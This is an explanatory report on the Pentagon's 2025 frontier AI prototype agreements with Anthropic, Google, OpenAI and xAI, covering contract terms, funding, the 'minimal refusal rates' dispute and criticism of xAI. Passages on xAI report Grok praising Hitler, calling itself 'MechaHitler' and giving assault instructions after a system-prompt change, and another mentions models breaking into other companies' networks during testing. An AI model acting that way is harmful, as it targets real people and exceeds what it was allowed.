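# The Pentagon's July 2025 frontier AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

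## What did the Pentagon buy, from whom, and for how much?

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype artificial intelligence (AI) tools for national security. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which limits what the government can pay but does not commit it to paying that much. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War. In 2026 the department set out to extend the agreements to classified networks, and its talks with Anthropic broke down in public.

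All four are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows" from them. In an agentic workflow, an AI system carries a task through several steps with some independence, rather than giving one answer to one question as a chatbot does. For example, it might search a set of maintenance records, compare them with stock levels and draft an order for a person to approve.

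### The office and the four companies

The department created the CDAO in 2022 by merging several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It is a central office that supplies the armed services and defense agencies with AI expertise and infrastructure. In mid-2025, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, key posts at the office had been empty since the change of administration, and there were rumors that the department might cut the office or fold it into another.

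The Pentagon had also only recently decided how to treat generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Task Force Lima, a CDAO group, studied the technology for almost 18 months and in effect approved it in December 2024, with technical guardrails and procedural precautions. Breaking Defense noted that the Marine Corps had told its people that autumn to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

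The companies had very different histories with government work. Anthropic said its first federal national security deployments began more than a year before the award. Its Claude models were already in use on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the company had built a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers.

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). By June 2025 its government partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory. It had also announced that it would work with the defense company Anduril on countering drones, one of several such partnerships mentioned in Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*.

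Google had the longest and most awkward record of military work. It had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot that the Brennan Center describes as using AI to sift drone and satellite footage. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google said it would not renew that contract, but it kept selling to the military. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, lists the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit as customers, and reports that Google's isolated cloud systems were authorized for secret and top secret data. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

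xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had almost nothing of this kind to show. On the day of the award Fortune (2025) reported that xAI wanted to start serving federal, state, local and national security customers, and the company launched a product line called Grok for Government that same Monday. Its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" six days before.

### OpenAI in June, the other three in July

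OpenAI's award came first, on 16 June 2025. OpenAI presented it as a pilot to transform the department's "administrative operations", with examples such as health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The official notice was broader, describing prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The department uses "enterprise" to mean its office and business functions. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's usage policy still prohibited customers from using its models to develop or use weapons.

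The next day a CDAO official said that more awards would follow, DefenseScoop reported. Breaking Defense quoted the official as promising partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks". Those awards came four weeks later.

In the July announcement, CDAO (2025) said the awards were meant to broaden the department's use and experience of frontier AI, and to teach the companies about national security needs so that they could serve those needs better. The office presented both aims as part of a "commercial-first" approach, in which the military adapts what industry already sells instead of commissioning its own systems. Doug Matty, who headed the CDAO, spoke of using commercial products for warfighting tasks and for intelligence and business systems.

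According to the same announcement, CDAO was already offering commercial models for general use. The combatant commands and the Joint Staff could use them through an Army workspace run on a product called Ask Sage, and others could use them through data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System. Most staff would not get chatbots through the new agreements, which paid for development work on top of this general access.

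It was less clear what the work would produce, and neither Anthropic nor Google described a particular prototype. Anthropic said it would help identify where frontier AI could matter most, build prototypes tuned on the department's data, and advise on how adversaries might misuse AI. Kelly listed what the department "may deploy" from Google: specialized AI chips in its cloud, an agent-building product called Agentspace, and its data centers in the contiguous United States. Task & Purpose asked the Pentagon whether the contracts would include control of live weapons systems, which the press release had not made clear.

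### How a prototype agreement works

Most federal contracts come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how an agency invites offers, audits costs and words its clauses. A prototype other transaction agreement (OTA), a binding agreement to develop a prototype, is exempt from many of those rules. Calibre Defence gives the usual rationale that lighter procedure attracts innovative companies that do not normally work for the military and speeds up development.

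The legal basis is section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code. An office generally starts by publishing a solicitation, which often describes a problem and leaves the solution to the bidders. It picks one or more companies and must show that the project qualifies, most often because a "nontraditional" defense contractor will do a significant part of the work. A company of any size counts as nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has performed no defense contract under the government's full cost accounting standards. The office and the company then negotiate terms that the regulation would otherwise largely dictate, including rights in data and inventions. The government commits an initial sum and can add tasks and funds later through numbered modifications. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the department may give the same company a production contract without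 a new competition.

Procurement records list the four 2025 awards as competitive, but they don't show whether a fifth company applied and lost. HigherGov, a commercial database that republishes federal procurement data, has entries for the awards to OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*). All four entries are marked "Competed", with "Program Solicitation" as the procedure and "Not Applicable" as the number of bidders.

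*Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense's daily list of large awards, includes no information about competition in the CDAO's entries. For ordinary contracts on the same page, it gives the number of offers for two Air Force contracts at Tinker base in Oklahoma (four each) and for an engineering order to BAE Systems (one). It also cites the legal justification for awarding an Army laser-detection contract to a single company without competition.

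OTAs are also harder for the public to track. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that they do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public site for tracking awards, because they fall outside the acquisition regulation. The main public source for them was an older procurement database, but in late February 2026 its website began sending visitors to SAM.gov, where they need a government login to see such records. The texts of the agreements were even harder to get. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September 2026 it reported on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

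### The award notices and AIQ Phase LLC

The four official notices are nearly identical. Each is for a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", with most of the work to be done in the Washington area and an estimated completion date of July 2026. For each agreement, the government obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 of research and development money at the time of award.

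xAI received its July award under its legal name, AIQ Phase LLC. The July contract notices list Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase, a San Francisco company, but do not mention xAI. The CDAO's announcement of the same day names xAI as a recipient, and the June 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* for federal buyers identifies the seller as "AIQ Phase LLC dba [doing business as] xAI", a company organized in Wyoming.

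| Company | Name in the notice | Agreement number | Dates in the procurement record | Award value in the record | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 to 15 June 2027 | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
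| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

### About one percent

The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of each agreement's $200 million ceiling. Across the four companies, that was about $8 million out of a combined ceiling of $800 million. The rest depended on the Pentagon later ordering more work. The procurement records, unlike the notices, omit the ceiling and value each agreement at "up to" the roughly $2 million already committed.

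Much of the coverage missed this. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon was "going to spend almost $1 billion", and PYMNTS's headline, *US Military Expands AI Investment With $800 Million in Contracts*, presented the sum of the ceilings as an investment. Google's own headline announced a "$200 million contract", although the text below it used the word "ceiling". DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* correctly said that the eventual sum was undetermined, but called the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, a standard type under which an agency places orders as needs arise. The official notices contradict that, because the department applied the label to several other contracts on the same page but not to these.

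On later evidence, OpenAI's award looks very much like the big Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals, run for years and guarantee only a small fraction of the money. Although Breaking Defense reported the $2 million in June, it set the award in "stark contrast" to those contracts because the notice gave a completion date only a year away.

A small first commitment is not improper. One of the Air Force contracts on the July list was worth about $464 million and had an initial obligation of $15,000. Brookings counted $7.2 billion obligated under federal AI contracts in 2026, roughly 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. A contract's ceiling shows how far the Pentagon could expand the work under the same agreement, but it is a poor guide to what a company has earned.

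### One year or two

The notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, a year after the awards, but Anthropic announced a "two-year" agreement, and The Decoder reported the same term for all four companies. By August 2025, the procurement records already listed an end date of 14 July 2027 for Google, Anthropic and xAI, so those agreements appear to have had two-year terms from the start. OpenAI's entry originally had an end date of 15 June 2026, which a later amendment moved to 15 June 2027.

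No public document establishes why the July notices give July 2026 as the completion date. It may have been the target for the first, funded portion of the work. Another possibility is that whoever adapted the wording from OpenAI's June notice kept its completion date. The July notices repeat the June one almost word for word, though "in both" became the garbled "in across warfighting and enterprise domains".

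OpenAI's extension came with hardly any money. HigherGov's entry, last modified on 31 March 2026, shows the award's value rising by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one modification that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February and another, covering classified networks, on 27 February. Either those changes added almost nothing to the committed funds, or the money had not appeared in the public record by the end of March.

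The entries for the other three companies are older. They date from August 2025, a month after the awards, so they cannot show whether the Pentagon added funds in 2026.

These entries also wouldn't include what the companies earned from the military under other agreements. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a separate one-year OTA for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Poulson observed that this was about 75% more than the government had committed under the far better known CDAO agreement. Sales through intermediaries are even harder to trace, because when the military uses Claude inside Palantir's software, the payment may well be made under a Palantir contract.

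## What do the contract papers require of the companies and the military?

For more than a year, the public knew about the four agreements mainly from award notices and press releases. The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language in March 2026, but neither OpenAI nor the Defense Department replied. In July 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

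The papers became public on 8 September 2026, when The Intercept reported on the more than 400 pages it had obtained through a public-records lawsuit. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) helped with the lawsuit and hosts the papers on its website. LASST works through the courts and public advocacy, mostly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology.

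The collection includes the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments, with many passages blacked out. OpenAI's papers include an amendment for classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents for the other companies. The outlet sued OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles, a dispute it disclosed in its coverage.

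### The stated purpose

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Intercept lists uses ranging from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. The four agreements also share a passage about repeatedly refining the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

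OpenAI had emphasized administrative work in June 2025, and The American Bazaar (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI's post left out the Pentagon's word "warfighting". The contract language suggests that the Pentagon's description was more complete. However, "autonomous systems" could mean weapons that pick their own targets, unarmed survey drones, or programs that repair computer networks, and none of the passages The Intercept quotes defines the term more narrowly.

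### Information sharing, exercises and risk forecasts

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that sets out what the companies and the Pentagon may learn from each other. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best large language models and advise it on strategy. They promised to give feedback on its plans for adopting frontier AI and to brief it on how their models perform, how customers use them or might soon use them, and where the technology is heading.

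Google's papers require the company to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how US adversaries use AI. One might expect an intelligence agency to give such briefings.

The department could in turn give the companies benchmark datasets, which are test problems for measuring how well a model handles a military task. It could brief them on operational missions and threats, to inform what they develop and release, and on its plans for adopting AI. The wording permits this sharing but does not require it, and it is unclear from The Intercept's account what the companies actually received.

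Much of this is normal for a prototype project. A developer can't adapt a model to military maintenance records without knowing what those records look like, and a benchmark is of little use unless it resembles the real task. The provision is more awkward for future purchases, because the four companies may see and comment on the department's plans for adopting AI while also hoping to sell it the products. A rival without such an agreement may not get to see the plans early or comment on them.

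Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also agreed to hold tabletop exercises with the Pentagon. Participants talk through a simulated crisis, such as a cyberattack on a port, to find gaps in a plan.

The companies also agreed to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict for the Pentagon what might go wrong with their own products, including models not yet released. The contracts' stated reason is that frontier AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

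### Is the collaboration too close?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that she doubted the companies were fit for that job. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. She thinks the labs' risk forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for the labs to rule on risks with life-or-death consequences, and wants independent assessment instead.

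The Pentagon still has a good reason to ask the companies, because hardly anyone outside a lab has used its next model, and any warning before release has to come partly from the developer. CDAO cited this kind of expertise in July 2025, when it credited frontier companies with pioneering work on the technology's benefits and risks. OpenAI has made a broader case for military work. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which concerns the Pentagon's department-wide portal for generative AI tools, it argued that the people responsible for defending the country should have access to such tools.

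Neither argument removes the conflict of interest, because a company that hopes for more orders has a reason to play down a flaw that might lose it an order. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by treating the companies' forecasts as one source of information and having someone else test them, but The Intercept quotes no clause that provides for this.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning and military conflict, said the papers appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the military work together. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She added that Anthropic and OpenAI were still claiming red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after they had signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. She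 thinks this casts doubt on the limits they say they have set.

The papers support Goodfriend's point about how close the companies and the military are. When the awards were announced, Bowden (2025) wrote in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the department could draw on the companies' workforces as well as their technology. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026 went further, providing for OpenAI engineers to help government staff install and use the company's system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

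Her remark about targeting and killing goes beyond the wording The Intercept quotes, which covers warfighting and intelligence but mentions neither. A company can also work on autonomous systems and still refuse to let its model direct a weapon. The visible passages aren't enough to support her remark, though the blacked-out ones may well do so.

### Did the companies' own rules apply in 2025?

Most of the evidence about limits on use comes from outside the contract papers. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that all uses under its agreement "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". These included the ban on weapons work that its official had mentioned to Breaking Defense. The policy, as The American Bazaar quoted it, also barred customers from using the service to "injure others or destroy property", which, read literally, would exclude much of what armed forces do.

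But these were the company's statements, and a usage policy restricts a government customer only if the contract makes it binding. The official notice for the award, which HigherGov reproduces, contains no such condition. The Intercept quotes no clause from the 2025 agreements that incorporates a company's usage policy, though one may exist in the many blacked-out passages. Without such a clause, OpenAI would have had to rely on its models' refusals and its freedom to turn down work. A company can also easily change its usage policy, and OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses only the year before.

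The most detailed account of Anthropic's terms is *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post thezvi wrote in early March 2026. According to the post, Anthropic's 2025 contract explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. Thezvi also wrote that the contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses and that the Pentagon later asked for one.

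The blogger relied partly on private sources and had not seen the wording. The blogger also acknowledges that nobody outside knew how much the protections depended on the contract and how much on a good working relationship. The blogger says the 2025 contract was for putting Claude on classified networks, but The Intercept says that was the subject of the follow-up deal that Anthropic refused to sign. Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir, so the blogger may have mixed together terms from more than one agreement.

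The "all lawful uses" standard lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. A commentator's post on longform.social quotes the department's AI strategy memo of January 2026, issued six months after the July awards, which called for "any lawful use" language in contracts. The memo also directed the department to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In late February, OpenAI published terms for classified networks that let the department use its system "for all lawful purposes".

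The 2026 amendments therefore probably added the standard to the agreements. This is an inference from the timing and, for Anthropic, from the blogger's account. No comparable account exists of what Google's and xAI's 2025 agreements allowed.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A model's refusal to do what a user asks can limit its use even where the contract sets no limits. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept.

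The deliverables in modification P00003, which expanded OpenAI's original agreement, include testing and improving "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to prepare them for certain "problem sets", but The Intercept found nothing in the paperwork to show what those were or which requests the models should stop refusing.

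OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 that indicates OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. If the released text is the version they agreed to, OpenAI accepted the clause.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the released text appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the language, the department agreed to remove it, and the signed agreement does not contain it.

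The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the papers The Intercept received is marked as a draft. The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.

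Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested to The Intercept that the document might be a draft. He said he did not know why the department had released it, promised a full explanation, and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the correct version.

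OpenAI concedes that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but it is unclear whether the company ever accepted it. Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if P00003 had contained the phrase and the amendment of 27 February had replaced it three weeks later. The February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is blacked out.

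The lawyer's first answer is weak evidence against OpenAI, because the lawyer may have relied on a file that officials had already mislabeled. Releasing the wrong version of a heavily negotiated document would be an ordinary mistake. The signed P00003 would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave it to The Intercept.

Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model", but it could also mean something milder. An intelligence analyst who asks for a summary of a report on bomb-making might get a refusal the developer meant for the general public, and a military customer could reasonably want that refusal removed. The model could still keep other safeguards. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Gov handled classified material better than the ordinary version but still refused some requests, and separate monitoring software could block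 or flag others. However, the quoted definition in P00003 includes no such safeguards, so Khlaaf's reading remains possible.

The duty to keep refusals to a minimum would matter more under an "all lawful uses" standard. In thezvi's account of the February agreement, OpenAI planned to block lawful uses it objected to with its "safety stack", the refusals and other technical controls around a model. The duty would weaken that protection.

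Khlaaf has a separate objection that applies whatever the final contract says. She told The Intercept that private companies should not be making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility, including decisions about guardrails. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, raised a related concern in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). She argued that contracts are increasingly replacing laws and regulations in setting the rules for military AI, and that they may be poorly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

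### What the redactions hide

Large parts of these contracts are not public. The government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables that the Pentagon added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The released papers therefore give a better idea of the meetings and briefings than of the software the companies were building.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February also has a "System Oversight" section, which is entirely blacked out. Its title suggests it may cover who monitors the military's use of the system and who can stop it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers it had received. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet produced Google's and xAI's amendments for classified networks.

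Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Readers cannot check this against the released papers. The weapons clause that OpenAI published, which thezvi reproduces, is narrower than Evans's summary because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

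The explicit ban on domestic surveillance came after the released amendment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced the added language on 2 March, three days after the amendment's date. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the added language.

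Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts. It is unclear how much the companies can see of the military's use of their models. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. Amodei said he did not know.

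## Why was xAI included, and what did critics object to?

The Pentagon has not published its reasons for choosing xAI. In July 2025, CDAO credited all four companies with pioneering work on AI's risks as well as its benefits. Critics thought this description did not fit xAI, whose chatbot Grok had publicly praised Adolf Hitler the week before. Some also suspected that Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration had helped his company win the award. A former Pentagon employee's account suggests that xAI joined the program late, but no public evidence shows that Musk's influence helped xAI get the contract.

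### What Grok posted, and how xAI explained it

Grok answers users in public on X, Musk's social network. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok was "significantly improved". On 8 July, it called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and recommended a Holocaust-style response to "anti-white hate". It also vilified people for having Jewish surnames. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) reports that it described Jewish representation in Hollywood as "disproportionate". Grok also wrote rape fantasies and gave step-by-step instructions for assaulting individual X users.

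xAI apologized and blamed a software update. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. It had unexpectedly brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Those instructions led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* explains. They were in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message, and xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. The company took the bot offline for a time, removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

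If xAI was right, a government version of Grok that never read posts on X would not have the same fault. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the Grok team had itself changed the prompt to nudge the model toward a particular view, and that a company or an adversary could do the same to a model the military relied on. Her point holds even if the change was an accident, because a developer can break a chatbot, as well as repair it, by editing its instructions.

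xAI's next model, Grok 4, raised a similar worry. After its release on 9 July, AFP reported that it appeared to consult Musk's positions before answering some questions.

On 14 July xAI (2025) announced its government product line, offering Grok 4, engineers with security clearances, and custom models for national security. The company had won both the Pentagon award and a place on a federal purchasing list, which let any agency buy its products. That afternoon, Grok still appeared to be calling itself "MechaHitler", according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*.

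### A late addition

The main account of xAI's inclusion is an NBC News report of 22 July 2025. Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO, told NBC that the office had held no talks with X or xAI by the time he left in March 2025. The program had been in development since the Biden administration, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, which relays the NBC report. Parham also said that xAI lagged on security authorization, the approval a product needs before it can run on government networks. xAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it promised models "soon" for classified settings, where Anthropic's Claude was already in use.

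Parham, however, left four months before the award and cannot say what happened after that. A company can answer a solicitation and negotiate a prototype agreement in four months, and the procurement record lists xAI's award as competed. CDAO presented speed as an achievement, saying it had used its own buying authority to show that defense acquisition could "move at the speed of emerging technology". A late entry would be improper if the office had waived steps for xAI that it required of the others, but nothing public shows whether it did.

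It is also unclear how many sources NBC's account relies on. The Deep Dive attributes the account's most repeated line, that the award "came out of nowhere", to a former Pentagon contracting official, apparently someone other than Parham. NBC's headline attributes the claim of a late addition to a single "former defense employee", who may be the same person. Accounts also differ on who said that xAI lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually leads to such contracts. The Deep Dive attributes the remark to the contracting official, while Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff attributed it to "analysts".

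### Musk's government role and access to data

Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, until May 2025. He was a temporary "special government employee", and federal conflict-of-interest law bars such employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances. Reuters (2025) reported in May that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data, possibly in breach of that law. On 28 May, before any of the four awards, Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urging the department to keep its AI contracting competitive.

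She wrote again about xAI on 10 September. In *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), the Office of Senator Warren summarizes her questions, which she wanted answered by 24 September:

- Did officials ever discuss the contract with Musk while he worked for the government?
- Did the contract go through a "DOGE review"?
- What was xAI's scope of work?
- How did the department plan to use Grok in its operations?
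- Who would be accountable for operational or security failures caused by Grok?

She also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other companies', according to Field, in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*.

Warren wrote that the circumstances "raise questions about whether" Musk received "inappropriate or undue consideration", but she did not claim to know that he had intervened. Answers to her first two questions could provide evidence for this suspicion, but none are public.

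The circumstantial evidence is mixed. Musk still had friends in the administration. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, points to Katie Miller, the wife of the president's deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller. She joined xAI after Musk left DOGE, and she promoted the new government products on the day of the award. But Musk and President Trump had fallen out in public in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts. A personal favor from the president in July is therefore unlikely, though other officials could have helped, or the decision could have been made before the quarrel.

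xAI's terms do not look like special treatment either. The company got the same ceiling and the same initial commitment as Anthropic and Google. But this says little about the main suspicion, which concerns why xAI was on the list at all.

Warren's concern about data was partly about what Musk had already seen. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, she wrote that he and his companies might be "improperly benefitting from the unparalleled access to DoD data" he had obtained at DOGE. Her office said this access had covered sensitive contracting, national security and personnel data. Musk's access made the question reasonable, but her office gave no example of xAI using such data.

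Warren also objected to what xAI might collect in future. She saw no sign that the contract limited how Musk could use data about national security or his competitors, and she feared that the department would find it hard to switch suppliers later. The released papers show that all four agreements allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and plans. The risk therefore applies to all four companies, though Musk has an unusual number of uses for such information because he also runs SpaceX, a large defense contractor. The papers are too heavily redacted to show whether xAI's agreement restricts his use of it.

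### Was Grok fit for military work?

On 15 July, the day after the announcement, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, attacked the award in a floor speech, calling it wrong, offensive and "dangerous" (Congressional Record, 2025). He demanded that the administration explain how the award happened, what the deal covered and why national security did not merit a higher standard.

Ten House Democrats asked more specific questions in a letter to Hegseth on 18 July. Laura Friedman of California led the group, which included Jamie Raskin and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). They asked whether the department had independently verified that Musk could not alter the government version of Grok by himself or see classified material through it. They also asked what safeguards would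 prevent unauthorized changes, and whether anyone had independently audited Grok since 8 July and confirmed that the causes of the outburst were gone.

The question of who can change Grok is central to the July incident because xAI itself said a change to the model's instructions had caused it. The Pentagon could largely address the concern by running a fixed copy of the model and approving every change to its instructions. The public record does not show whether xAI's agreement requires this.

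In her September letter, Warren also complained that Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when asked about historical events and natural disasters. Her office conceded that such errors are common to all generative AI, but in her view Grok was different because Musk had asked X users to help train it on things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". She also quoted a claim that Grok would "happily" advise users on committing murders and terrorist attacks. In a later letter, Warren (2026) attributed that claim to a February 2025 Vox article, so it concerned a version older than Grok 4.

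The evidence that Grok had weak safeguards is better than the evidence that it was less accurate than its competitors. Its posts of 8 July were an actual failure that continued in public for hours. None of this shows that Grok would have made more mistakes than Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT on military tasks, and no public comparison from the time of the awards settles the question.

Critics also objected to what xAI had not published. According to The Verge, as cited in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed new safeguards because their models seemed to be approaching a high risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. xAI had mentioned no such protections. In Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian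 think tank, said xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" of the values its models were meant to follow.

The lack of published test results from xAI fits poorly with CDAO's praise for companies that pioneer work on AI's risks. xAI may have tested its model without publishing the results, and the Pentagon could have asked for them privately, but the Pentagon has not said that it did.

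### How the Pentagon answered

The Pentagon defended xAI's inclusion by saying that other frontier models had also produced "questionable outputs". It said it would manage the risks during prototyping, and that models needed authorization for each network they would run on.

The last point is a fair reply to Schumer, who spoke as though the award would put Grok into national defense systems. The agreement funded prototypes, and Grok would still need separate approval before anyone could use it on a given network. The comparison with other models is less convincing. All of them produce false statements, but Grok's posts followed a change made by xAI, and a one-time approval might not catch the next such change. The Pentagon's reply also did not explain how it had chosen xAI.

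Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, offered a better argument for including a fourth company. He told Reason that the equal awards suggested the department would compare the companies' models and stop using inferior ones. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the models' internal settings would endanger national security. Having several suppliers would also make the military less dependent on any one. But this arrangement is a safeguard only if the department tests the models against each other and drops the ones that do badly.

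The lawmakers got no public answer. When DefenseScoop asked whether Hegseth would reply to Warren, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department "responds directly to the author" of congressional letters. It may have replied privately. In February 2026, six Democratic senators were still asking whether the department had reviewed Grok's earlier incidents, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). None of the six had signed the 2025 letters, so the department may have answered those letters anyway. In July 2026, Warren complained of a "continued refusal" to answer Congress about AI contracts, which suggests any reply she had received did not satisfy her.

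### Testing, security and bias across all four awards

Some of the criticism applied equally to all four companies. DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had checked, before making the awards, that the models were safe enough for military use. A defense official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices". The official declined to answer follow-up questions.

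Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought this was a missed opportunity. He wanted the office to say plainly that it would work with the companies on test and evaluation, the military's process for checking whether a system works as intended. He also expected it to study their red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. When he ran the center, he said, he kept sensitive details private but felt he owed the public an account of how testing was done.

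Shanahan did not object to experiments, but for operational use he wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to run its own tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the department their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since the government could do much more with these than with access to a finished product. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

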